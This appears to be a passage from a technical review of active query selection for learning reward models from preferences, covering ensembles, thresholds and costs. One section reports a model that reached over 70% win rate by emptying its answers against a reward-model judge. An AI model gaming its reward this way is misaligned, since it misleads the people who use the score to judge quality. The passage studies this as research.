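Twelve people took part in a user study with the coffee scene. Each answered ten questions on each of two tasks under four conditions, with or without the informed prior and with or without an explanation that named the feature the robot was unsure about. Both the prior and the explanation significantly improved the learned reward, and using them together worked best. The explanations also made the questions easier to answer, reducing reported workload from about 25 to 17 on a scale from 0 to 100.

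The study's task was easier than it would be in practice because the robot had the correct list of neglected features in every condition and a simulated person provided the demonstrations. Explanations can also do harm if they continue for too long. In the simulations with one neglected feature, their benefit peaked after a few questions and then declined, because answers about that feature alone don't show how to weigh it against the others. One participant was likewise unsure how much to prioritise the named feature.

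The approach requires a short list of named features. A language model's reward depends on thousands of internal features that nobody has labelled as relevant or irrelevant, so a developer can't correct them one by one.

### When selection begins to help

Shin and colleagues used simulations to measure how the value of ensemble disagreement changes as labels accumulate. The table gives the reward model's accuracy on new pairs. The maze tasks started with 5 random labels and the running-robot task with 50.

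| Task | Labels | Random selection | Ensemble disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 10 | 81.8% | 81.7% |
| Small maze | 15 | 86.7% | 91.6% |
| Medium maze | 10 | 64.6% | 65.0% |
| Medium maze | 15 | 68.6% | 78.3% |
| Running robot | 100 | 81.4% | 85.2% |
| Running robot | 150 | 87.3% | 94.2% |

In the mazes, using disagreement made no difference with 10 labels but a clear difference with 15. The running robot has about four times as many input variables and needed more labels to reach a similar accuracy.

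These numbers are optimistic for human data because the labels contained no mistakes. When a question has two equally likely answers, a perfectly reliable response provides one bit of information, while a response from someone who is right 75% of the time provides only 0.19 bits. At that rate, 15 perfect labels carry as much information as about 80 noisy ones. Melo and colleagues put typical agreement between annotators at 60% to 75%, so this much noise is normal for language data.

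On language data, the number of labels doesn't predict whether disagreement helps. Disagreement didn't help with 4,096 labels in Gleave and Irving's experiment, but it helped from the early rounds in Dwaracherla and colleagues' experiment, which updated the predictors after every 32 labels. Those predictors kept their initial differences, and the system could choose from the 4,950 possible pairs of 100 answers instead of from 16 pairs. The simulated judge also followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, which human judges don't.

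A single predictor's reward gap seems to take longer to become useful. The least-confidence rule had shown no benefit by 4,096 labels, and in Zhao and Jun's experiments the smallest-gap rule started slowly and caught up later. This makes sense because a gap is informative only once the predictor's scores are roughly right. The width of a pair doesn't depend on the answers, so it is useful from the first label if the features are good.

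None of this establishes how many labels a developer needs before it is safe to switch from random selection. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) found that ensembles, dropout and several other uncertainty estimates performed inconsistently across three preference datasets. Testing the switch on new data requires labelling a random set for comparison and another set to measure accuracy. If a developer has only 500 labels in total, this test would use up many of them and could still miss a gain of two or three points.

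## Accuracy at equal label budgets

A fair test of selection methods gives each method the same number of labels. This is easier to do by ranking pairs than by setting a threshold, so researchers have mostly used ranking in these tests. Their results are therefore better evidence about scores than about thresholds.

### Entropy and disagreement on a simulated robot

In *B-Pref*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) directly compared two uncertainty scores, the entropy of a single predictor and the variance of the probabilities from an ensemble. They used the PEBBLE learning method to train Quadruped, a simulated four-legged robot, to walk. For each batch of questions, the system drew a random pool of clip pairs and asked about those with the highest scores. Other versions chose pairs at random, spread their choices as widely as possible over the robot's states (coverage), or combined coverage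 with one of the uncertainty scores. Each version ran ten times with 1,000 labels and ten times with 2,000.

Both uncertainty scores, entropy and disagreement, led to better walking than random selection. Coverage didn't, and it made selection slower. Lee and colleagues discuss entropy and disagreement as one group and don't say which is better. *DUO* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes the two as performing similarly with simulated teachers.

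A simulated teacher that always prefers the clip with the higher true reward is a favourable case for entropy, because it gives the same answer every time it sees a pair and so adds no aleatoric uncertainty. Lee and colleagues also built less reliable teachers. One gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, and another chooses at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities. A short-sighted teacher gives more weight to the end of a clip, so the reward ten steps before the end counts 35% as much as the last. Another teacher skips pairs in which neither clip is good enough, and another reports a tie when the clips are nearly equal.

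Results with the teacher that reports ties suggest that asking about two similar clips isn't always a waste. This teacher reported a tie when the clips' rewards differed by less than 10% of the robot's current average for a clip of that length. If the robot averaged 30 points per clip, a difference of 2 points was a tie. Choosing questions by either uncertainty score led to more ties than the other methods did, but the robot still walked better.

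In training, a tie corrects the predicted preference towards 50% by an amount equal to its distance from 50%, so a prediction of 90% gets a correction of 0.4. Ties can therefore correct the members of a divided ensemble, but they add little to a single predictor that already predicts about 50%. On Quadruped, teachers that reported ties or skipped pairs were more useful than the perfect teacher.

These results don't account for the effort of answering questions. Feng and colleagues object that choosing by entropy burdens people with pairs they find hard to judge, a difficulty that doesn't affect a program giving the answers. Lee and colleagues also trained the robot with three reward models, so their test doesn't show that one reward model can train a robot as well as three. It does suggest that one predictor's entropy can choose questions about as well as an ensemble's disagreement.

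### When a better reward model doesn't give a better robot

Choosing questions by a score that improves the reward model may not improve the robot's behaviour. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses this to explain why elaborate selection methods often barely beat random selection in robot tasks. PEBBLE draws its questions from its whole record of what the robot has done, and many of the clips in that record show behaviour that the robot no longer shows.

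Suppose the record contains 900 clips of falls and 100 recent clips of walking, and the reward model is 70% accurate on both. One set of labels raises accuracy on falls to 90%, and another raises accuracy on walking to 90%. Accuracy over the whole record is 88% with the first set and 72% with the second. But once the robot no longer falls, the reward model has to rank ways of walking, so the second set is more useful.

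Hu and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a task in which the agent, a point, had to move across a square to a goal. They plotted the clips that PEBBLE chose at random and by ensemble disagreement, and found that these typically lay outside the area the agent was currently visiting. Restricting the questions to recent clips helped the agent learn substantially better. The learned reward could differ from the true reward, but it gave the agent clearer guidance from its current position.

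The full QPA method uses a single reward model and no uncertainty score. In most tasks, it picks pairs at random from the ten most recent runs. It also trains the robot on more of its recent experience and cuts each labelled pair into many shorter ones. With the same number of labels, QPA clearly outperformed PEBBLE and SURF on all six locomotion tasks, although both of those methods ranked pairs by the disagreement among three reward models. QPA also did well on three robot-arm tasks.

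The extra training techniques account for some of this lead. However, when Hu and colleagues added the parts of QPA to PEBBLE one at a time, restricting the questions to recent behaviour helped on its own. In another test, they tried to explore more widely by drawing 20% or 50% of the questions from the whole record, and performance fell.

The problem mainly affects systems that reuse old experience. Christiano and colleagues' original method trains on new behaviour, so its queries are about that behaviour. The same is true of a chatbot that writes new answers for each batch of questions. A fixed collection of answers, like the one in Gleave and Irving's experiment, can become outdated as PEBBLE's record does.

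### Disagreement about current behaviour

QPA's success could mean that disagreement is useless, or only that PEBBLE looked for it in the wrong clips. Feng and colleagues' method, DUO, keeps the ensemble but restricts where it looks. It chooses questions as follows:

1. Calculate how probable the actions in each stored run are under the robot's current policy.
2. Draw runs with above-average probability, favouring the most probable, and cut them into pairs of clips.
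3. Drop every pair for which all three reward models favour the same clip.
4. Rank the remaining pairs by the difference between the highest and lowest of the three predicted preferences.
5. Group similar pairs from the top of this ranking, and ask about one pair from each group.

Unlike QPA, DUO can use an old run if the robot would still behave that way. Steps 3 and 4 combine the two ways of measuring disagreement. If the three predictions for a pair are 55%, 75% and 95%, they all favour the same clip, so DUO drops the pair. A pair with predictions of 48%, 51% and 52% passes step 3 because the predictions favour different clips, but it ranks low because they differ by only 4 points. A pair with predictions of 10%, 60% and 90% ranks near the top.

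Step 5 groups similar pairs of clips by the reward differences that the model predicts between the two clips at each moment. It sets the number of groups automatically, so the number of questions in a batch varies even though DUO ranks the pairs.

Feng and colleagues tested DUO on three locomotion tasks and four robot-arm tasks, with budgets from 200 to 10,000 labels and five runs per task. On the locomotion tasks, DUO beat nearly all of the five other methods, though QPA was slightly ahead on a running task. DUO was clearly the best on three of the arm tasks. On the fourth, opening a door, all the methods finished at about the same level, but DUO learned faster and used only about 2,760 labels, while the others used almost their whole budget.

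DUO also spread its questions over a longer part of training, which could have explained its lead. Feng and colleagues therefore gave the rival methods a similarly long questioning period on the quadruped task. All of them improved, but DUO stayed ahead. Removing any of DUO's three parts (current behaviour, disagreement or grouping) made it worse, so disagreement seems to help when the questions already concern the robot's current behaviour. QPA was slightly better than DUO when the teacher made random mistakes.

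In a small test, a real person who already knew the task answered 150 questions for each method to teach the quadruped to stand and wave its right hind leg. The robot trained with DUO succeeded in all ten trials, while the one trained with PEBBLE hardly stood up. Because the test used one person and one training run per method, it shows that DUO can work with human answers but not how large its advantage usually is.

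### Human labels favour disagreement, with enough variety

People are less consistent than simulated teachers, so human labels are a harder test for entropy. Melo and colleagues used existing human comparisons of Reddit post summaries. Each method started with 320 labels, then repeatedly added labels for the 320 comparisons it ranked highest. They ran each experiment five times.

A predictor's score was the average logarithm of the probability it gave to the choices people made. This measure rewards justified confidence as well as correct predictions. If two predictors both favour the option a person chose, one that gave it 90% scores −0.11 and one that gave it 60% scores −0.51.

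In Melo and colleagues' experiments, ranking by an ensemble's information gain alone was no better than random selection on Reddit posts, as Gleave and Irving also found. The ranking did help when the same predictors were tested on summaries of news articles. The full score, which adds a term for unusual prompts, did better on both tests. With about 24,000 labels chosen by this score, a predictor matched one trained on all 92,858. Part of this gain comes from the variety of the prompts rather than disagreement.

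Variety mattered because information gain alone often selected the same post repeatedly. Only about 70% of the prompts in a batch were distinct, so roughly 96 of the 320 questions concerned a post that was already in the batch. In the first batch, the same post sometimes appeared more than ten times. Selecting by the full score gave almost entirely distinct posts until new ones began to run out. The full score's saving over random selection stayed between 31% and 33% when the researchers took the features from language models with 70 billion and 140 billion parameters. Information gain alone still gave no benefit with these larger models.

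Melo and colleagues also tested total entropy in place of information gain, keeping the term for variety, and information gain did much better. They apparently used the same ensemble for both scores, so the difference comes from removing the aleatoric part of the entropy. This is the clearest evidence that disagreement can beat a predictor's overall uncertainty on human preference data. It also fits the near-tie between the two scores in robot simulations, where there is little noise to remove.

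The experiment measured only how well the predictor matched human choices. Melo and colleagues showed in an artificial example that a better predictor led to better answers, but they didn't fine-tune a language model with the predictors from their main tests.

### Moderate gaps and varied features

A single reward model's features can also help separate useful pairs from mere close calls. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) compared eight ways of choosing pairs for one reward model, including smallest gap, largest gap and BatchBALD, a version of information gain for whole batches. None used disagreement among separately trained predictors. Each method ranked pairs and requested labels in batches of 125 to 1,000, and another reward model supplied the labels.

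The best method was a form of D-optimal design. For a batch of pairs, it calculates the determinant

|Σ p(1 − p) ddᵀ|

where d is the difference between two answers' features in the reward model's last layer and p is the predicted preference. It then looks for the batch with the largest determinant. The determinant grows when the pairs differ in many directions, while p(1 − p) reduces the weight of pairs with a predictable winner.

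These two factors favour moderate gaps. Suppose there is only one feature and the reward gap equals the difference in that feature. The information from a pair is then the squared gap times p(1 − p):

| Reward gap | Predicted preference | Information |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.44 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.17 |

The best pair to ask about has a gap of about 2.4. This is above ADPO's threshold of 1.5, so ADPO would use the predictor's label instead of asking a human. With many features, the best pairs can have smaller gaps, because two answers can differ a lot and still get similar scores.

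Shen and colleagues ran the test on two datasets with answers from three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. They measured how well each reward model ranked 500 new answers to a prompt and how good its top choice was. D-optimal design did best on both measures and varied least over five runs. Smaller batches helped it further because the predictor could learn from each batch before choosing the next.

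They also let the system compare answers to different prompts. Every method became more efficient, and choosing by entropy improved the most, though D-optimal design still did best. One likely reason for entropy's improvement is that answers to different prompts rarely have similar features, even when their scores are equal, so fewer of the pairs with close scores are near-duplicates.

### Why clear differences can help fine-tuning

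Large gaps can be useful when the labels train a language model directly. In Melikidze and colleagues' experiments, 30 open language models from 12 families answered each of about 60,000 prompts. An ensemble of small networks estimated each answer's reward and the uncertainty of that estimate, and each method used these estimates to select one pair of answers per prompt. A large language model then scored both answers for qualities such as truthfulness and helpfulness, and the answer with the higher average score was labeled as preferred.

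The researchers used each set of labels to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO and, separately, to train a reward model. The table shows the improvement over the starting model in percentage points. The fine-tuning figure is the average across mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and general answer quality.

| Method | Pair it asks about | Fine-tuned model | Reward model |
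|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two answers | +4.6 | +27.8 |
| InfoMax | The pair with the most uncertain preference | +1.6 | +29.7 |
| DTS | Two answers that each look best in a random draw from the ensemble | +2.3 | +22.4 |
| MaxMinLCB | A reliably good answer and its strongest rival | +1.6 | +23.0 |
| DRTS | The best answer in one draw and the worst in another | +12.7 | +31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | The pair with the largest plausible gap | +12.0 | +33.9 |

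Melikidze and colleagues count a difference as meaningful if it is at least 0.8 points in the fine-tuning column or 2 points in the reward-model column. Selecting purely by ensemble uncertainty (InfoMax) was therefore worse than random selection for fine-tuning and not clearly better for the reward model. The two methods that select for large gaps did best in both columns. More than half of DRTS's lead over random selection in fine-tuning came from the test of general answer quality, and most of the rest came from truthfulness.

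The methods can choose different pairs from the same answers. Suppose the ensemble estimates rewards of 3 ± 0.5 for answer A, 2.5 ± 0.8 for B and −1 ± 0.5 for C. InfoMax selects A and B, because the probability that A is preferred could be anywhere from 31% to 86%. DeltaUCB selects A and C, because their rewards could differ by as much as 5. A system that sends pairs below a confidence threshold to a human would send A and B but leave A and C to the predictor.

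Melikidze and colleagues suggest that large gaps help because their labels contain less noise. If the true gap between answers A and B is 0.5, people prefer A only 62% of the time, so 38 out of 100 labels would train the model to favour the worse answer. With a gap of 4, fewer than 2 in 100 would do so. A correct label is also more useful when the gap is large, because it moves the model away from a bad answer instead of one that is nearly as good.

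A predictable label can therefore be useful for training even if it provides little information. The reward model may already predict that A beats C, but the language model still has to be trained to write answers like A. DPO's reward gaps start at zero, so its first updates on A and C are full-sized, however confident the separate ensemble was.

This doesn't explain why A and C should be labeled at all. One of Melikidze and colleagues' baselines collected no labels. It compared answers from two Qwen models, with 0.6 and 32 billion parameters, and always counted the larger model's answer as the winner. It had the best fine-tuning result, +13.7 points, but the worst reward model, at +10.0. It also did much worse when the researchers replaced DPO with other training methods, while DRTS and DeltaUCB remained among the best.

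The result therefore only partly conflicts with a low-confidence threshold. ADPO also trains on pairs with large gaps but uses pseudo-labels for them, and most of its improvement came from those pseudo-labels. A system could ask people about A and B to improve the predictor, then train the language model on the predicted winner of A and C. Whether that would match DRTS depends on how often the predictor is wrong when its confidence is high.

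In their experiments, fine-tuning on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs with large quality gaps, chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB, produced a better model than fine-tuning on 60,000 random pairs. Reward models improved more gradually and needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match those trained on the full dataset without active selection. These savings may depend on the variety of the 30 models that wrote the answers, because a single chatbot rarely writes one excellent and one terrible answer to the same prompt.

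### A negative result with newer models

*Random Is Hard to Beat* tests whether choosing answer pairs with large reward gaps helps when all the answers come from the model being trained, and finds no consistent benefit over random selection. It uses Muldrew and colleagues' rule, which selects prompts with varied output and then the pairs with the largest DPO reward gap. The experiments cover four language models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. Each model first learned from good example answers, then trained with DPO for 625 steps, using the same number of labels whether selection was random or active.

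The labels came from six automatic judges. Three were reward models: DeBERTa (weak), Skywork (strong) and Beaver (specialized for safety). The other three were versions of GPT-5. In each experiment, the judge that provided the labels also measured the win rate, or how often it preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's. The researchers repeated every experiment three times.

The paper gives 27 comparisons of average win rates, and random selection was ahead in 17 of them:

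| Data | Comparisons | Random selection ahead | Active selection ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Helpfulness | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| General instructions | 9 | 6 | 3 |

With the GPT-5 judges, random selection beat active selection in all six comparisons, by 3 to 19 percentage points. In two of them, active selection left the 7-billion-parameter model with a win rate of about 49%, slightly below its starting point. Small differences are less reliable. If results have a standard deviation of 3 points across runs, the difference between two averages of three runs each has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so a real gain of 2 or 3 points could go unnoticed.

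The win rate can also rise while a model fails badly. A 2-billion-parameter Gemma model learned to score well with the Beaver judge by writing shorter and shorter answers. Its answers to 16 test prompts averaged 206 characters at the start and were all empty by step 500, while its win rate rose above 70%. The researchers therefore also measured accuracy on seven standard benchmarks, including tests of commonsense questions.

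Active selection sometimes prevented such a collapse. On the harmlessness data, Gemma lost an average of 9.6 points of benchmark accuracy with random selection and the Beaver judge, but gained 0.1 with active selection. The runs varied so much that one bad run out of three probably caused most of the loss. The paper suggests that active selection might reduce the risk of collapse in fragile models, though it takes about 20 times as long per cycle.

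The full results support this only weakly. The table lists every case in which either method lost more than nine points on average.

| Data | Model | Judge | Random selection | Active selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | Gemma | Beaver | −9.6 | +0.1 |
| Harmlessness | Gemma | DeBERTa | −12.4 | −0.4 |
| Harmlessness | Llama | DeBERTa | −11.5 | −0.9 |
| General instructions | Llama | DeBERTa | +1.1 | −9.4 |
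| General instructions | Llama | Skywork | −10.4 | −0.7 |
| General instructions | Qwen | Skywork | −9.4 | −9.5 |
| General instructions | Gemma | Skywork | −9.6 | −9.4 |

Random selection had six such losses and active selection had three, one of them in a case where random selection was stable. If each loss reflects one bad run among the 81 for that method, chance could easily produce this difference.

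The researchers suggest that active selection failed because the models had already learned a great deal in pretraining, and because a random sample of their own answers is varied enough. The selection rule may also have contributed, because the DPO gaps it ranks all start at zero. DRTS and DeltaUCB also selected for large gaps, but they estimated the gaps with a separate ensemble and chose among answers from 30 models.

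The negative result therefore applies to one selection rule. The experiments didn't include an ensemble, a score for variety, or a rule that requests labels when the gap is small, as ADPO does. They also leave open whether the result holds for models much larger than 7 billion parameters, or for tasks such as programming and long reasoning problems.

### Thresholds at equal budgets

None of these experiments compares a threshold on one predictor's uncertainty with ensemble disagreement at the same number of labels. Lee and colleagues tested both scores but used them to rank pairs instead of applying a threshold. Ji and colleagues used a threshold for ADPO, but the closest method to an ensemble that they tested was dropout.

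With a fixed predictor and a fixed pool, ranking and a suitable threshold select the same pairs, because the threshold can be set so that only the 500 pairs with the smallest gaps fall below it. The two rules differ only when the predictor or the pairs change. A fixed threshold then usually sends more questions to people early in training, while ranking spreads them evenly over the batches.

Lee and colleagues' results suggest that this timing matters little by itself. They compared a constant number of questions per batch with schedules that started with twice or half as many, keeping the total the same. Neither schedule gave a large gain in most tasks. However, both followed a formula, whereas a threshold depends on the predictor's uncertainty and could trigger more questions when the robot starts doing something new.

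A direct test would combine each score with each rule, adjust the thresholds so that all four versions use the same number of labels, and add random selection as a baseline. It would need human labels, because the scores differ most when answers are inconsistent. It would also need to use pseudo-labels in every version or in none. If results had a standard deviation of 3 points across runs, each version would need about 18 runs to reduce the standard error of the difference between two versions to one point.

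## What each approach costs

Two methods that use the same number of labels can require very different amounts of computation and human effort. An ensemble takes more computation than a single predictor, and a threshold with an error guarantee takes extra labels to calibrate. Human effort also depends on which pairs a system selects, because people judge some pairs faster and more reliably than others.

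### The items on the bill

Apart from waiting time, the cost of a project is roughly

cost = (n + m)c + RKt + N(a + Ks)

The first term is the cost of human answers, with n labels for training and m for calibration, at c per label. The second is the cost of training K predictors R times, at t per predictor each time. The third is the cost of having a language model write N candidate answers, at a cost of a per answer, and having every predictor score every answer, at s per score.

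The table shows example costs for one predictor and for an ensemble of five. These are based on 2,000 training labels and 500 calibration labels at $1 each, and ten retrainings at $20 per predictor. The system considers ten pairs of answers for every training label, or 40,000 answers in total. The prices for writing and scoring them come from *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026), which compared human and AI preference labels at equal cost. For a model with 8 billion parameters, it used rates of $0.05 per million tokens (word fragments) read and $0.08 per million written. Each prompt and each answer has 500 tokens.

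| Item | Grows with | One predictor | Five members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training labels | Questions asked | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Calibration labels | Precision of the threshold | $500 | $500 |
| Training | Members and retrainings | $200 | $1,000 |
| Writing candidates | Candidates | $3 | $3 |
| Scoring candidates | Members and candidates | $2 | $10 |
| Total | | $2,705 | $3,513 |

Candidate answers are cheap to generate here because the model is small. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), a comparison of human and AI annotators, lists a price of $168 per million output tokens for GPT-5.2 Pro, a large commercial model. At that rate, the 40,000 answers would cost about $3,400, more than all the labels. Random selection would need only a tenth as many answers.

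Scoring with a pairwise predictor can also take a lot of compute, because 100 answers to one prompt form 9,900 ordered pairs. In an ensemble, each member scores all of those pairs.

A system with a guaranteed threshold needs calibration labels, whether it uses a single predictor or an ensemble. A system that always asks about the 50 most uncertain pairs in a batch doesn't need them, whichever uncertainty score it uses.

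Waiting time depends mainly on the number of rounds. If people take a day to answer each batch, ten rounds take at least ten days. Five ensemble members can train at the same time on five times the hardware. Without that hardware, training them adds to the delay, as it did in Shin and colleagues' study with human participants.

Larger batches reduce the time spent waiting for human labels. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) divided labelling between people and an AI model over several rounds. Collecting the human labels in rounds improved accuracy by up to 4.2% over collecting them all at once, but even smaller batches brought no clear benefit. They recommend about two batches, because each extra round requires more computation and more waiting.

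### When an ensemble pays for itself

In the illustrative bill, training five members costs $20 × 5 × 10 = $1,000, and training one predictor costs $200. The ensemble therefore costs $800 more to train. At $1 a label, it has to save more than 800 labels to be worth using, or 808 if scoring is included. In general, ignoring scoring, the break-even point is

labels saved = (K − 1)Rt / c

Saving 800 of 2,000 labels would be difficult. Melo and colleagues' full method, which combined an ensemble with a term for variety, needed 33% fewer labels than random selection on Reddit summaries. The same percentage here would save 660 labels. But their ensemble used small networks on top of a frozen language model, and these networks are much cheaper to train than five full models. If each member cost $1 to train instead of $20, the ensemble would only have to save 40 labels to break even. Retraining the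 $20 members twice instead of ten times would lower the break-even point from 800 labels to 160.

An ensemble should be compared with a single predictor that also selects its questions. If random selection needs 2,000 labels, selection by a single predictor's width score needs 1,500, and selection by an ensemble needs 1,300, then the ensemble saves 200 labels, not 700.

### What a label costs

Recent prices for human preference labels are hard to find. Banerjee and colleagues estimate $1.30 to $1.55 per label, based on crowdworker costs in a 2022 project. Those workers talked to chatbots and tried to provoke harmful answers, so the estimate doesn't measure the price of a simple comparison.

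The cost of a human judgement can also be estimated from working time. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), a study of individual preferences, recorded 21 people making 2,100 judgements on each of two datasets. A judgement took 56 to 57 seconds on average, which would cost about $0.24 at an illustrative wage of $15 an hour. Explaining the judgement afterwards took another 4.6 to 5.1 minutes, which would raise the cost to about $1.50.

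Poor answers raise the price further. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), which compared how people and language models interpret the word "they", 100 crowdsourced answers cost $40.98. The researchers discarded the work of unreliable annotators but still had to pay for it, so 100 usable answers cost $93.33.

AI labels usually cost far less than human labels. Banerjee and colleagues paid about $0.01 per preference pair for helpfulness and $0.02 for summaries, including writing the answers. Nearly all of this was spent on judging, because the AI judge voted 32 times on each pair. A single vote on helpfulness cost about $0.0003.

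AI preference labels have been cheaper than human ones for years. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimated $0.06 for an AI label and $0.67 for a human one. In *HRLAIF* (2024), three human judgements of one pair cost ¥6.3, while an AI model's ranking of nine answers, equivalent to 36 pairs, cost ¥0.32.

The type of task and the choice of model can affect cost as much as whether a person or an AI answers. For short TikTok comments, *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports $0.083 per human label and about $0.001 per GPT-5.2 label ($28 for nearly 26,000). In the sentiment study, by contrast, GPT-5.2 Pro cost about $0.36 per example, not far below the £0.41 the researchers paid for three crowdworkers.

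### How expert labels change the answer

Expert preference labels cost more, mainly because each judgement takes longer. In *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026), people who compared pieces of code and explained their choices earned about €15 an hour and were expected to judge six pairs an hour, or about €2.50 per pair. *LexPilot* (2026), which tests AI legal advice in Chinese, paid legal experts $15 an hour and students $7 through the same annotation service. Academics cost more. The 12 researchers who annotated papers for *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026) spent roughly 160 hours, at an estimated staff cost of €6,300, or about €39 an hour.

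The table shows how many labels the ensemble has to save to recover the extra $800. The specialist is a hypothetical person who charges $150 an hour and takes ten minutes per pair.

| Source of the label | Price | Labels the ensemble must save |
|---|---|---|
| AI judge with 32 votes | $0.01 | 80,000 |
| Crowdworker, short comment | $0.083 | 9,600 |
| Crowdworker, preference pair | $1.30 | 615 |
| Specialist | $25 | 32 |

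With AI labels at a cent each, the ensemble would almost never pay for itself. With specialist labels, it would pay for itself if it saved just 1.6% of a budget of 2,000 labels. But detecting such a small saving would take a very large number of experimental runs, so a developer may never find out whether the ensemble was worth it.

Expert prices also make calibration expensive. At $25 a label, 500 labels cost $12,500, more than 15 times the extra cost of training the ensemble. Ranking avoids this expense but doesn't guarantee an error rate. A developer who needs the guarantee could calibrate with fewer labels and accept a stricter threshold, which would send more pairs to the specialist.

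### The cost of choosing

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, a cycle of choosing pairs and updating the model on one H200 processor took 180.93 seconds with active selection and 8.95 seconds with random selection, a 20-fold difference. The extra time went to generating and scoring a pool of candidate answers. The scores came from one language model, so the 20-fold figure does not show how long an ensemble would take.

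The ratio is high because random selection takes almost no time, but the overhead costs little. If the processor costs an illustrative $4 an hour, the extra 172 seconds cost 19 cents, less than one human label at $1. The extra computation would pay for itself by saving only one human label every five cycles, but it brought no consistent benefit in these experiments.

The choice of uncertainty method can affect computing time even more than the choice of pairs. PreferenceEKF, the method in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, avoids training an ensemble by tracking the uncertainty of one network with an extended Kalman filter, a technique that engineers use to estimate a changing quantity from noisy measurements. It works as follows:

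1. Train the network briefly on eight labelled pairs and record its weights along the way.
2. Find the 200 directions in which the weights varied most, and represent the uncertainty as a normal distribution over them.
3. Draw 100 sets of weights from this distribution and use them like ensemble members to find the pair with the highest information gain.
4. Ask for a label on that pair, update the distribution using only the new label, and return to step 3.

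On 12 simulated control tasks with 60 queries each, PreferenceEKF took an average of 12.1 minutes, and an ensemble of five took about five times as long. A Laplace approximation of the whole network took 355 minutes. PreferenceEKF still took 9.9 minutes with randomly chosen pairs, so selection added only 2.2 minutes.

The researchers acknowledge that the comparison favoured their method, because the other methods retrained on all the labels after every answer. A developer could retrain less often by collecting answers in batches. But when the researchers reduced the other methods' training to match PreferenceEKF's, the ensemble, dropout and the Laplace approximation no longer learned the preferences well.

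PreferenceEKF also predicted choices better. In a test with five samples or members per method, it gave the preferred item a typical probability of 80%, compared with 60% for the ensemble and 46% for dropout. With 100 samples or members, which meant training 100 networks for the ensemble, the figures were 77%, 73% and 49%.

This advantage came from learning more from each label rather than from choosing better questions. Active selection clearly improved the ensemble, but PreferenceEKF did about as well with random pairs as with actively selected ones. With labels from real crowdworkers, no method predicted the choices well, and active selection did not beat random pairs for any of them. All the methods' reward models also worked about equally well for training robots.

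The results on calibration are less certain. On one task with three runs, PreferenceEKF had the lowest calibration error, while the actively trained ensemble had the best Brier score. The preferred item always came second in the data, which could make a confident predictor look well calibrated, depending on how the researchers grouped the predictions. The networks were also tiny compared with language models, and the researchers don't know whether the method would work at that larger scale.

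### What each threshold buys

Xu and colleagues provide the most complete measurement of accuracy against cost, using a stronger AI judge in place of the human. Their preference predictor, trained on 6,766 pairs, answers when its SNGP uncertainty factor u is at or below a threshold. Otherwise, the pair goes to DeepSeek-R1, a large model that reasons at length before it answers. For comparison, they also sent the same number of randomly chosen pairs to the judge.

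The two benchmarks were RewardBench, which has 2,985 pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning, and RM-Bench, which has 11,943 pairs designed to mislead predictors that rely on style.

| Benchmark | Threshold on u | Pairs sent to the judge | Accuracy, uncertain pairs sent | Accuracy, random pairs sent | Seconds, uncertain | Seconds, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | None sent | 0% | 87.3% | 87.3% | 107 | 107 |
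| RewardBench | 1.45 | 1.9% | 88.0% | 87.2% | 156 | 149 |
| RewardBench | 1.40 | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% | 245 | 208 |
| RewardBench | 1.35 | 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% | 540 | 361 |
| RewardBench | 1.30 | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% | 609 | 541 |
| RewardBench | All sent | 100% | 92.3% | 92.3% | 1,113 | 1,113 |
| RM-Bench | None sent | 0% | 68.0% | 68.0% | 518 | 518 |
| RM-Bench | 1.45 | 2.0% | 68.7% | 68.5% | 632 | 625 |
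| RM-Bench | 1.40 | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% | 1,113 | 1,093 |
| RM-Bench | 1.35 | 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% | 2,200 | 1,979 |
| RM-Bench | 1.30 | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% | 3,007 | 2,615 |
| RM-Bench | All sent | 100% | 88.1% | 88.1% | 5,642 | 5,642 |

On RewardBench, sending the 274 most uncertain pairs to the judge raises accuracy by 1.9 points, while sending the 1,715 least uncertain pairs raises it by only 0.7. If people were as accurate as the judge and charged $1 a label, each point of accuracy would cost about $144 for the most uncertain pairs and about $2,450 for the least uncertain.

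The returns fall much more slowly on RM-Bench. Accuracy rises by about 2.8 points per 1,000 judge calls at first and by 2.5 points just before the last threshold. The predictor makes so many mistakes on this benchmark that additional judge calls keep correcting them. A threshold that is close to optimal on one kind of data can therefore be far too strict or too lenient on another.

Uncertain pairs also took the judge longer. At a threshold of 1.35 on RewardBench, they added 433 seconds, compared with 254 for the same number of random pairs. Selection by uncertainty was still more efficient, reaching 89.2% in 245 seconds, while random selection took 541 seconds to reach 89.1%.

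People might not improve accuracy in the same subjects as the judge. On RM-Bench, at the lowest threshold, the judge raised accuracy from 59.5% to 83.5% in mathematics but only from 67.1% to 73.2% in chat. A model that reasons step by step has an advantage in mathematics, and a crowdworker without the relevant training might not correct those errors.

Xu and colleagues then used the system to train a language model on about 20,000 prompts, with four answers each. Sending 18.3% of the pairs to the judge gave a win rate of 29.8% on Arena-Hard, a test of difficult user questions, compared with 28.1% without the judge and 28.5% with a similar number of random calls. These differences are small compared with the apparent noise. When random selection sent 6.4% of pairs to the judge, the win rate fell to 26.5%, below the rate without the judge, even though the judge was more accurate than the predictor.

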